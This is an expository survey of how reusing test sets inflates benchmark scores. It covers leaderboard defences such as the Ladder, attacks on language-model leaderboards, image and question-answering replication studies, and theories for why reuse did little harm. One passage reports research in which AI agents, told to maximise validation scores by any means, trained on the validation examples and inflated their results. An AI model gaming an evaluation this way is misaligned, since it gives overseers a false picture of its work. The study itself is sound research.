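The proof that this works relies on differential privacy, a property designed so that organisations could publish statistics without exposing any individual. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing one record hardly changes the probability of any output. A developer who sees only such outputs learns very little about any single test example, and so has little to overfit to. The protection weakens as the developer asks more questions, but the whole exchange still reveals little about each example, even if the developer uses one answer to choose the next question.

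The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the developer overfits fewer than about n² times. In the experiment with random attributes, it reported the classifier's accuracy to within its four-point threshold. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The proof requires far more data than that experiment used. Its formula gives a test set of about 11 million examples for answering 1,000 questions to within four points, with a 5% risk of failure and a budget of one overfit. Comparing against training accuracy also works poorly for neural networks that have memorised their training data, because nearly every check would use up some of the budget. The proof allows the organiser to avoid this by comparing against a different estimate, such as accuracy on a validation set.

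### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, is designed to keep the best score accurate, not every submission's score. The organiser chooses a step size. The Ladder scores each submission on the test set and compares the result with the best score published so far. If the new score is better by more than the step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the developer learns only that the submission did not beat that score by more than the step.

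This limits how many different histories a developer could see. With a step of five points, the published score can change at most about 20 times, regardless of the number of submissions. By Blum and Hardt's count, about 360 bits can record everything the Ladder publishes over 1,000 submissions, and fewer than 600 bits can do so for a million. By comparison, 1,000 exact scores on 10,000 examples could take about 13,000 bits. The union bound therefore has far fewer possible models to cover, and the worst-case error grows only as (log k / n)^(1/3).

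The majority-vote attack barely works against the Ladder. On average, only seven or eight of 1,000 random lists would set a new record, even with no minimum step. The attacker learns almost nothing about the rest and can combine only those few. In the simulation with 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error under attack was no larger than expected from the luckiest random list. The formal guarantee is looser, ensuring only that the published best score is within about 16 points of the true value for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples with a five-point step.

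A fixed step is also hard to choose before a competition begins. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically, requiring each improvement to exceed the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They tried it on 1,785 entries to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. Near the top of the leaderboard, it only swapped a few neighbouring places, and those differences were not statistically significant. The trial shows that the Ladder does little harm when there is hardly any overfitting, as in that competition, but for the same reason it could not show any benefit.

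In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt adds noise to the Ladder and lowers its error from about n^(−1/3) to about n^(−0.4). For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error falls from 4.6 points to 2.5, while the best conceivable rate would give 1.0. Getting any closer to that rate would also mean beating the best known bounds for the general problem of adaptive questions. The simple version of the Ladder also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls, although it still concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable.

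An easier option for organisers with enough data is to rank contestants only on examples for which nobody has received a score, as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends. For a series of contests, *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests keeping several test sets and turning the old test set into a validation set after each round.

### When there are many ways to be best

The Ladder works because there is only one best score, which can improve by a clear margin only a limited number of times. Many language model benchmarks report separate scores for mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks, and users weight these differently. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026), Allouah and Duchi study how long a test set stays reliable when each weighting has its own winner.

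They give an example with two tasks and three models. The first model has error rates of 10% and 90% on the two tasks, the second 40% on both, and the third 90% and 10%. If both tasks count equally, the second model beats the first, with an average error of 40% rather than 50%. If only the second task counts, the third model is best, with an error of 10%. Each model in turn becomes the best for some users, so a leaderboard that serves all of them has to report a new result with each model.

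Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of models in which each new model beats all the earlier ones by a set margin under some allowed weighting of the tasks. If every weighting is allowed, this length grows exponentially with the number of tasks. An attacker can submit such a sequence and combine each model with a small random guess about the labels. Each submission is the best so far under some weighting, so every guess receives a score and the Ladder no longer protects the test set.

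The test set needed to keep the best scores accurate to a fixed margin grows with the number of submissions, k. For any fixed number of criteria, its size grows with log k, as it does for models chosen in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the size grows with √k, so n examples support about n² submissions, the same limit that Steinke and Ullman found for arbitrary questions. Going from a thousand submissions to a million only doubles the number of criteria at which this happens. Announcing only the winner's name for each weighting does not help, because the attacker can recover the scores through repeated comparisons. Restricting users to one task at a time helps a great deal, because the size then grows with √k only when there are about as many tasks as submissions.

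Allouah and Duchi also built a defence called the Frontier Ladder. It updates its records only when a model clearly improves on the earlier ones under at least one weighting of the criteria, and it adds noise to what it publishes. When there are few criteria, it needs about as little data as the theory permits, but when there are many, it can't avoid the √k increase in the data required.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked archived results from four language model benchmarks. HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite belong to a project for standardised testing of language models, LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, and the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models whose weights anyone can download. For each benchmark, they picked two existing models that tended to fail on different questions and built thousands of routers, each of which randomly assigned each question to one of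 the two models. They submitted these routers and combined the promising ones by majority vote into one final router. This attack works like the one on yes-or-no labels, except that the choice for each question is between two models.

The attacker saw one of two restricted kinds of feedback. Under single-score feedback, the leaderboard published a router's overall score only if it set a new record. Under task-by-task feedback, it published a router's scores on all the tasks unless some earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The table shows results from 250 trials, each with a new random split of the questions into a leaderboard set and a held-out set. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on the held-out questions, and the table gives its 90th percentile across trials. A false winner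 is a final router that came first against the real models on the leaderboard questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Leaderboard questions | Score gap, task-by-task | Score gap, single score | False winners, task-by-task | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
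| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. On average, task-by-task feedback produced false winners in 95% of trials, and single-score feedback produced them in 49%. No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial.

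The kind of feedback mattered most clearly on HELM Lite. With a single score, the random routers set only two new records in all 250 trials combined, so the attacker got almost no information. Task-by-task feedback revealed the scores of nearly 13,000 routers in an average trial. LiveBench was vulnerable even with a single score, probably because the leaderboard's share of its questions was so small. The perfect rate on the Open LLM Leaderboard is less impressive because the router had only seven real models to beat.

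On HELM Capabilities, publishing only improvements of at least half a point cut the false-winner rate to 66.8% with task-by-task feedback and to 8.4% with a single score. Requiring larger improvements lowered the rates further, but it can also hide real progress.

These results weaken Blum and Hardt's reassuring argument that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves, because that protection depends on there being a single ranking to improve. Still, Allouah and Duchi say they have demonstrated a vulnerability and do not know how often ordinary development runs into it. A laboratory that trains models to be useful does not submit 32,768 random combinations of two existing ones. Allouah and Duchi suggest that settling the matter would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh data.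 *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that the reused benchmarks researchers have studied have often stayed useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests. The best-known evidence comes from new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

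## What new test sets for old image benchmarks found

By 2018, researchers had been tuning models on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs for almost ten years. If that reuse had inflated the scores, the same models should do worse on new photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) by building a new test set with the same procedure as the original. They did the same for ImageNet a year later.

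### Rebuilding CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10's creators took its photographs from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails found by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Paid students picked out the ones that clearly showed one of the ten kinds of object. Many suitable thumbnails were left over, so Recht and colleagues could build their new test set from the same source. They traced every CIFAR-10 photograph back to its search term and matched the proportions of the terms, which mattered because the terms can be unexpected, such as "stealth bomber", the most common one for airplanes.

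One member of the team took the role of the original students and chose about 9,000 candidate images under the original instructions. Another took the role of the researcher who had checked the students' work. The team removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10 photographs, ended up with about 2,000 images, and ran no classifier on them until the set was complete.

All 30 models tested did worse on the new test set than on the old one. The accuracy of two standard network designs, VGG and ResNet, fell from about 93% to about 85%, and the best model's fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. Yet the ranking hardly changed, and the best model's lead over a standard ResNet grew from 4 points to 8. Even tiny gains on the old test sometimes carried over to the new one. Cutout, which blanks out patches of the training images, raised one network's accuracy by only 0.12 points on the old test but by about 1.5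 points on the new one.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the ImageNet replica in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* from Flickr pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Like ImageNet's creators, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed, for example, a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the team could choose new pictures with about the same selection frequencies as the old ones.

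The 2019 paper also tested a few more models on the new CIFAR-10 photographs. Its main results were:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New test photographs | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Drop in accuracy | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Best model, old and new score | 98.4%, 95.5% | 82.9%, 72.2% |
| An early neural network, old and new score | 88.5%, 77.5% | 56.5%, 44.0% |
| Gain on the new test per point gained on the old | 1.69 points | 1.11 points |

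On both benchmarks, models' new scores rose almost linearly with their old ones, and the ranking stayed almost the same. ImageNet's top model slipped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new pictures. The size of the drop was more worrying. On the competition's more lenient measure, which gives a model five guesses per picture, the score of the best model of 2018 fell by about as much as top scores had risen in five years.

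### Separating overfitting from harder photographs

Let A(S) be a model's score on the old test set S, and A(D) its true accuracy on the kind of data that S came from. Let S′ and D′ be the new test set and the kind of data it came from. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on the old test set inflated the old score. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, the effect of any distribution shift between the old and new photographs. The last is the generalization gap, the random error from sampling the new test set. Since nobody had used the new photographs to choose a model, the ordinary sampling formula applies to this gap. With 10,000 photographs it is at most about one point either way, at 95% confidence, so a drop of 11 points must come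 almost entirely from the other two.

For a single model, those two can't be told apart, because nobody knows A(D). Recht and colleagues therefore compared models of different ages. Later models lost fewer points on the new photographs than early ones did. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points, while a classifier of a type that predates modern image networks lost 12.5. Adaptive overfitting should have inflated the later models' scores more, because they had more rounds of tuning on the test set behind them. They would then have lost more points than the early models, and progress on the new photographs might even have levelled off.

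This comparison needs some care, since a harder test doesn't lower every model's score by the same number of points. Comparing error rates gives a different impression. The best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older classifier's nearly doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

A simple model in the 2019 paper helps here. Suppose that each photograph has a difficulty, that difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that each classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels a photograph of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Averaged over all photographs, its accuracy is

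Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to each model's accuracy gives a score on a new scale. If the new photographs are uniformly harder, meaning that μ rises and σ stays the same, every model's score should fall by the same amount.

This is almost exactly what happened on CIFAR-10. The best model and the older classifier, a VGG network, both lost about 0.45 units. The best model's loss would take the VGG network from 93.0% to 84.8%, and it scored 84.9%. So the later models' smaller losses in percentage points don't show that they coped better with harder photographs. But they do leave little room for overfitting. If one point of the best model's original 98.4% had come from overfitting, the same calculation would put its new score at about 93%, but it scored 95.5%.

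ImageNet fits slightly less well. Applying the loss that fits AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition, to the best model predicts a score of 73.7%, but the model scored 72.2%. Either slight overfitting or a wider spread of difficulty in the new pictures could explain the difference.

Recht and colleagues also point out that their test can't detect overfitting if reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because the ranking and the line would not change. Ruling this out would take new photographs drawn at random from exactly the same source as the old ones.

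Fregonara and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that any such inflation is small. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, tuning on the test data gave networks an advantage of 0.1 to 0.2 points. When they scored the same networks on the replica's 2,000 photographs, that advantage was no longer distinguishable from noise. A drop of 3 to 15 points is far larger than the original advantage, though their search was much less intensive than the field's.

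### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle competitions come closer to the ideal experiment. Kaggle usually splits a competition's test examples at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit answers for all of them without knowing which examples are in which part. They see only their public scores during the competition, and the private scores determine the winner. A random split draws both parts from the same distribution, so the difference between a submission's public and private scores comes from overfitting and chance.

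Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private accuracy was mostly within two points and about as likely to be negative as positive, as chance alone would produce. The busiest of these, about predicting voting outcomes, drew 35,247 submissions and had nearly identical public and private scores, but the public part of its test set alone had almost 250,000 examples.

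Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. The worst was a competition on recognising surfaces from robot data, whose organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they all came from the brain recordings of seven people. In the remaining three, the public or private part contained between 90 and 209 examples.

Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. Excluding the smallest test sets limits the conclusion, because in theory those are the first to become unreliable with repeated use. The study is strong evidence about large test sets and suggests that 10,000 examples is a reasonable minimum.

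It also found signs of mild overfitting. Among the top tenth of entries to an insurance competition, public accuracy was about one point too high. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, a statistical test mostly found more large gaps than chance would produce, and more often among the top entries than among teams' first attempts. Part of this may be an artefact, because the test assumes that submissions are independent, but many contestants use the same software. Even a trivial gap is statistically significant with hundreds of thousands of examples.

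### Lost digits and new reading questions

MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recreated them from the original handwriting collection. They adjusted their image processing until their versions of the training digits matched the official ones almost pixel for pixel, then applied the same processing to the missing test digits.

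| Model | Error on the official 10,000 digits | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5, a 1990s image network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Errors rose for every model in the table, by at most 0.41 points, and the models' ranking barely changed. Overfitting may account for some of the increase, but probably not all of it. The nearest-neighbours method, which gives each digit the label of the most similar training digits, has very little to tune, and its error still rose by 0.24 points. All the models were scored on the same official test digits, so if those happened to be slightly easy, every model's original error would look lower. Almost half of those digits came from 48 Census Bureau employees with neat handwriting.

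Yadav and Bottou also explain why a ranking can stay reliable after the scores behind it no longer are. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong. If the first alone misclassifies 40 digits and the second alone misclassifies 10, the comparison depends only on those 50 digits, and chance effects common to both classifiers cancel out. The conclusion that the second is better would remain valid, at 95% confidence, even if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments the first classifier's error rate of 2% is uncertain by half a percentage point, which is more than the difference between the two classifiers. The calculation assumes that researchers fix the comparisons in advance, so it does not cover deliberate attacks like the majority vote.

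In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built a new test set for SQuAD, a language benchmark. Each SQuAD question is about a short passage from Wikipedia, and the answer is a phrase in the passage. They took the mid-2016 versions of 48 articles that SQuAD's creators had sampled but not used, and had crowdworkers write questions under nearly the same instructions. They then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. They scored the models by F1, which measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer.

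The average difference between old and new scores was only 1.5 points. A model that scored one point higher on the old test scored, on average, 0.92 points higher on the new one, so better models lost slightly more, as overfitting would predict. One older model fell from 77.2 to 76.5, and the best fell from 95.1 to 92.3. However, when the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set, their average also fell, from 95.1 to 92.4. People had not been tuned to the old test, so the new questions were probably a bit harder for anyone scoring near the top.

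Miller and colleagues also compared models' scores on SQuAD's hidden test set with their scores on its public development set, which researchers had used heavily to choose between models. The scores matched closely except for three models, whose developers had trained them on the development questions.

Changing the source of the passages lowered scores far more. With questions written by the same procedure, models lost an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Years of reuse had hardly affected the SQuAD scores, but those scores poorly predicted how well the same models would do on product reviews.

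### A bias in the ImageNet replica

The large drop on ImageNet was unexplained until Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in how the replica matched selection frequencies. Suppose nine out of ten workers select a picture. If it comes from ImageNet, whose creators had already removed doubtful pictures, it is probably as clear as that figure indicates. If it comes straight from a Flickr search, where many pictures are unclear, it is more likely to be a doubtful picture that got so many votes by chance. Matching pictures on measured frequency therefore tends to pair an ImageNet picture with a harder new one.

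Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the replica, although the replica had scored slightly higher in the first round of judging. They also reran the matching on the 2019 data with five workers per picture instead of ten. As the explanation predicts, noisier measurements led to a harder test set, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14.

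Correcting for the bias reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. A different statistical method left a drop of 4.6 points. The researchers could not determine how much of the remaining drop came from overfitting and how much from distribution shift, but if the correction is roughly right, overfitting explains at most a few points.

The correction also weakened one of the original arguments. Each point gained on the old test now went with a gain of 1.01 points (±0.09) on the new one, so there was no longer clear evidence that later ImageNet models gained more on new pictures, and no clear evidence that they gained less. The relation between old and new scores was still linear.

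Pictures that show several objects are another reason for the drop. ImageNet accepts one label per picture, so a model's answer is marked wrong if it names another object in the picture. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to the replica having more of these pictures. This explanation may overlap with Engstrom and colleagues', because workers may have disagreed more often about pictures with several objects, so the two effects can't simply be added.

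### How much a preserved ranking is worth

An accuracy figure for ImageNet depends heavily on how the test pictures were chosen, which readers of the figure never see. Recht and colleagues built two other versions of their replica from the same pool of Flickr pictures. On the version made of the pictures that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On the version matched to ImageNet, it was 11.8 points lower. All the pictures had correct labels, yet the difference between these two versions was about as large as the range of accuracies among the networks developed after AlexNet. A claim that a model is 83% accurate, or better than people, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pictures were used.

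Rankings held up better than scores, partly because the studies compared very different models. The ImageNet models scored between 21% and 83% on the old test, so a few points of inflation would hardly change their order. Models with similar scores did change places. On the new Wikipedia questions, one SQuAD model dropped from 62nd to 71st, and one of the top 30 CIFAR-10 models fell four places. These results are therefore much less useful for choosing between two models half a point apart than for judging whether the field has progressed.

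Rankings also stay the same only if researchers exploit the test set to a similar extent. Fregonara and colleagues cite work by Koleiev and colleagues (2026) in which one model, deliberately tuned on the test data, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. Rankings can also change when the data change. The model that came first on SQuAD was fifth on the Amazon reviews.

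Later work has mostly upheld the central finding. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a second replica of CIFAR-10, made with different annotators, and reports a strong correlation between models' scores on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. In September 2026 Allouah and Duchi still accepted the replications as evidence that models' relative progress on image benchmarks was real, but doubted that they offer the same reassurance about leaderboards with many separate scores. The claims about the size of the ImageNet drop and the extra gains of later models have weakened.

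None of these studies explains why reusing the test sets so much did so little harm, though theorists have proposed several reasons. The studies also mostly cover models whose training data researchers knew. GSM1k, a later test made of new mathematics questions, covered many language models whose training data researchers did not know, and its results were less uniform.

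## Why reuse did less harm than theory allows

In theory, a developer who exploits every score can inflate accuracy by an amount on the order of √(k/n) after k submissions on n test examples. At that rate, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would have become useless years ago, yet the studies with new test data found at most a few points of inflation. Theorists have offered several compatible explanations, most of which concern either how similar the models are or how little researchers learn from each score.

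### Models that make the same mistakes

The union bound adds up each model's chance of a misleading score as though no two models could have misleading scores at once. But if two classifiers get the same photographs right and wrong, their scores are off by the same amount, so testing the second adds no new chance of a misleading score.

Mania and colleagues, in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. With the same accuracies but independent mistakes, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

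This agreement makes comparisons steadier because, as Yadav and Bottou pointed out, only the pictures that exactly one of two models gets right affect the comparison. If two equally accurate models disagree in this way on a share d of the n test pictures, the standard error of the difference is

√(d/n)

On ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, the standard error of the difference between two models' accuracies is 0.17 percentage points when the models disagree on 15% of pictures, and 0.28 points when they disagree on 38%.

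Agreement between models tightens the union bound only slightly. With the ordinary bound, an organiser can score 257,397 models, each with a true accuracy of 75.6%, and be 95% confident that every score is within one point of the true value. Accounting for agreement raises that number about fourfold. But the error bound grows so slowly with the number of models that, for a fixed number, it shrinks by only about 4%. Mania and colleagues reach 100 million models by assuming that some pictures are easy for every model and that models err independently on the rest. Real models don't err independently on the hard pictures, so the estimate is probably too cautious.

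All these figures are for models chosen in advance. If a developer instead follows a fixed rule for choosing each model based on earlier models' exact scores on 50,000 pictures, there are up to 2.5 billion possible third submissions, so even 100 million models would not cover three rounds. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can help in this adaptive case too, provided that a fairly small set of models resembles everything the developer might have submitted. They did not test this condition, but they found that the 20 highest-scoring designs from an automated architecture search on CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.6% of photographs, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent. Why models are so alike remains unclear, and the study covered only image classifiers.

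### More possible answers

The majority-vote attack exploits yes-or-no labels, where learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer. With 1,000 possible answers, a wrong guess rules out only one of them. Feldman and colleagues proved that if a test has m equally likely classes, the inflation can't exceed about

√(k ln n / (nm))

as long as the number of submissions k is well below n/m. Reaching a given inflation therefore takes a number of submissions that grows at least in proportion to m. For their own fast attack, it grows with m². The size of the effect is surprising, because identifying one of 1,000 classes takes only ten bits, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no label.

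Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They gave the attacker the outputs of a standard classifier that was about 75% accurate, so the attacker could concentrate on the pictures where the classifier was least confident and choose only among its top few guesses. The best attack gained about three points with 5,000 submissions. With the same number of submissions, a majority vote on 50,000 yes-or-no labels would gain about ten points.

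The experiment also showed that this protection weakens when the right answer is usually one of a classifier's top two guesses, because the attacker then faces something close to a yes-or-no question, however many classes the benchmark has. The protection is weaker with fewer classes, too. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the formula gives a limit only 2.2 times lower than for two classes.

### What researchers forget and ignore

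A worst-case attacker remembers every score and uses them all at the end. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, ask how much the theory improves if people don't behave like that. They represent an analyst's knowledge as a state that changes with each new result and determines the next question. One type of analyst favours recent results, so that the influence of older ones shrinks at each step by a factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1. After t questions, ignoring constants, the error is at most about

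√(K log t / n), where K = log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ)

K is roughly the number of past results that still matter to the analyst. It is 1 when λ is 0.5, about 22 when λ is 0.9 and about 460 when λ is 0.99. As λ nears 1, the analyst forgets almost nothing and the bound approaches the worst case. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for the opposite kind of analyst, who forms a view early and gives less and less weight to new results.

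Both habits sound familiar, but Zrnic and Hardt did not measure how real researchers behave. Their analysis also relies mainly on an organiser who adds noise to the answers, which ordinary leaderboards don't do. Researchers can also forget a score but keep using the code that earned it, and so keep using what an earlier team learned from the test set. The ImageNet network ResNet, for example, used data preparation and testing methods taken from AlexNet.

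Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers in effect run the Ladder themselves, by responding mainly to clear improvements. Suppose a developer makes 50 submissions and learns only which ones set a new record. If seven do, the first submission must be one of them, and the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. Specifying which of these ways occurred takes 24 bits, while specifying 50 exact scores on 10,000 examples could take more than 600. Allouah and Duchi's attacks showed that this protection is weaker when a leaderboard publishes many separate scores.

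### Recipes short enough to dictate

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang found the other explanations unsatisfying. They considered the claim about forgetful researchers untestable and the assumption of independent mistakes hard to verify. They also pointed out that the result about many classes assumes an unnatural data distribution.

Their own explanation starts from the length of a model's description. Only about 2^k models have a description of k bits, so a union bound over all of them limits the error to about

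c√(k/n)

where c is a small constant. The limit does not depend on how many models the developer tried or how cleverly the developer used the scores. A recipe of a few hundred bits simply has too little room to record the quirks of 50,000 test pictures.

A list of a network's millions of parameters would be too long to give a useful bound. But other researchers can do without that list. They start from random values, follow the published training recipe, and get a similar score with different parameters. Arora and Zhang therefore count only the bits in the recipe. They require the recipe to work for most random starting values, so that a developer can't rely on a lucky choice.

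The length also depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The expert knows everything discovered before then but nothing discovered since. This reader would understand "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is an old technique. Batch normalization has to be explained, because researchers invented it later and may have adopted it precisely because it raised scores on popular test sets. Spelling out its formula takes about 100 bits.

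Arora and Zhang wrote such recipes for two ImageNet networks and measured each recipe's length in bits. The table shows error rates with five guesses allowed per picture.

| Network | Measured error | Length of recipe | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 1,032 bits | 7.39% to 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 980 bits | 8.08% to 10.35% |

The ranges reflect two choices. Arora and Zhang counted English text at either one bit per character or ten bits per word. They also did the calculation with and without assuming the expert knew AlexNet, whose developers had worked mainly on an earlier version of the ImageNet data.

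By this estimate, reuse can have hidden at most about three to five points of error, however many models researchers tried. This bound is far tighter than the worst-case theory, which guarantees nothing after thousands of submissions. It is still too loose to confirm that ResNet-152 is really better than DenseNet-264, since their measured errors differ by only 0.8 points. The count also involves judgement. Allowing ten bits per word, for instance, assumes that a vocabulary of 875 words would be enough for deep learning, by analogy with the simplified English of aircraft maintenance manuals.

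### A test with agents that can start afresh

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu tested the description-length argument with software agents, which, unlike people, can restart with no memory of earlier test results. The agents ran on Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, and could write and run training code. An explorer agent tried up to several hundred versions of a model and saw the validation score of each. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent compressed the recipe into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh reproducer agent then received this prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code or notes.

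The eight datasets ranged from census records to ImageNet and text from Wikipedia. The explorers produced 41 new best scores, and reproducers given 32-token prompts came within 5% of the explorer's score on 38 of them. One recipe for a small language model contained about thirty departures from the defaults but still worked when cut to 16 tokens. At eight tokens it lost details such as the batch size, and performance fell sharply. On the six datasets where Bertran and colleagues tried an empty prompt, the reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts conveyed what the explorer had learned.

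In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each version beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, it did at least as well on untouched test data as an explorer that saw full scores. This supports Blum and Hardt's explanation, because it suggests that a developer can make the same progress knowing only whether each score is a record. With 50 submissions and at most seven records, the theory guaranteed the accuracies on the five classification datasets to within 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual gaps between validation and test accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

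Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the argument fail. They told explorers to maximise validation performance by any means and gave them direct access to the validation examples. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 photographs to 200, or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation examples. Of the 102 new best validation results, 38 were more than 10% better than the corresponding result on untouched data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts matched none of these 38, but matched 58 of the other 64.

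The last result is less impressive than it looks. The explorers had trained on the validation data, which the reproducers did not have, so the explorers' gains could hardly have survived. The experiment shows that compression exposes blatant cheating, but it gives little evidence about luck that accumulates slowly through scores. The 5% margin also lets a reproducer pass while falling almost five points short of an explorer with 94% accuracy, so the test would miss the small inflation that reuse might plausibly cause. The formal guarantee is loose too. For 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and a validation set of 5,000 examples, it allows an error of about 20 points.

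Claude also differs from Rip van Winkle because it learned about deep learning from text written long after CIFAR-10 and ImageNet appeared, so it understands "batch normalization" without the 100 bits of explanation. If the field's standard techniques are overfitted to the old test sets, a short prompt can call up those techniques without revealing the overfitting. The untouched data would not reveal it either, because Bertran and colleagues made their validation and test sets for these benchmarks by splitting the same evaluation data in half. Their results are good evidence that an agent learns little about its validation set in a single search, but weaker evidence about what a whole field learned over a decade. One of the eight datasets, an artificial set of gene measurements, avoids this problem, and the short recipes worked there as well.

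### Where tuning does cause trouble

In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment with 36,000 models, choosing settings on the test set raised average test accuracy for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. But in 35 of them, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs with new data splits and random starting values. On CIFAR-10, this variation was 0.21 to 0.29 points, more than any design gained. The largest gain on any benchmark, 2.8 points, came on a language task with only 2,767 examples to divide between training, validation and testing.

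The average ranking hardly changed when every design was tuned on the test set, but rankings from single runs were less stable. Within one run, tuning on the test set instead of the validation set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of designs on average, depending on the benchmark. But two runs that both used the validation set ordered 2.5 to 7.2 pairs differently. For a leaderboard based on single runs, ordinary randomness is therefore a bigger concern than this kind of tuning.

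Studies of small datasets and more adaptive searches are less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examines cases where a search replaces a good setting with one that has a better validation score but does worse on new data. Overtuning differs from an inflated score, because a score can be too high even when the search has picked the best setting it tried.

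A reanalysis of tuning runs from seven earlier collections left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved results on new data. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the search ended with a setting that did worse than the first one tried. The collections differed widely: one had almost no overtuning, while two others had severe cases in more than 15% of runs.

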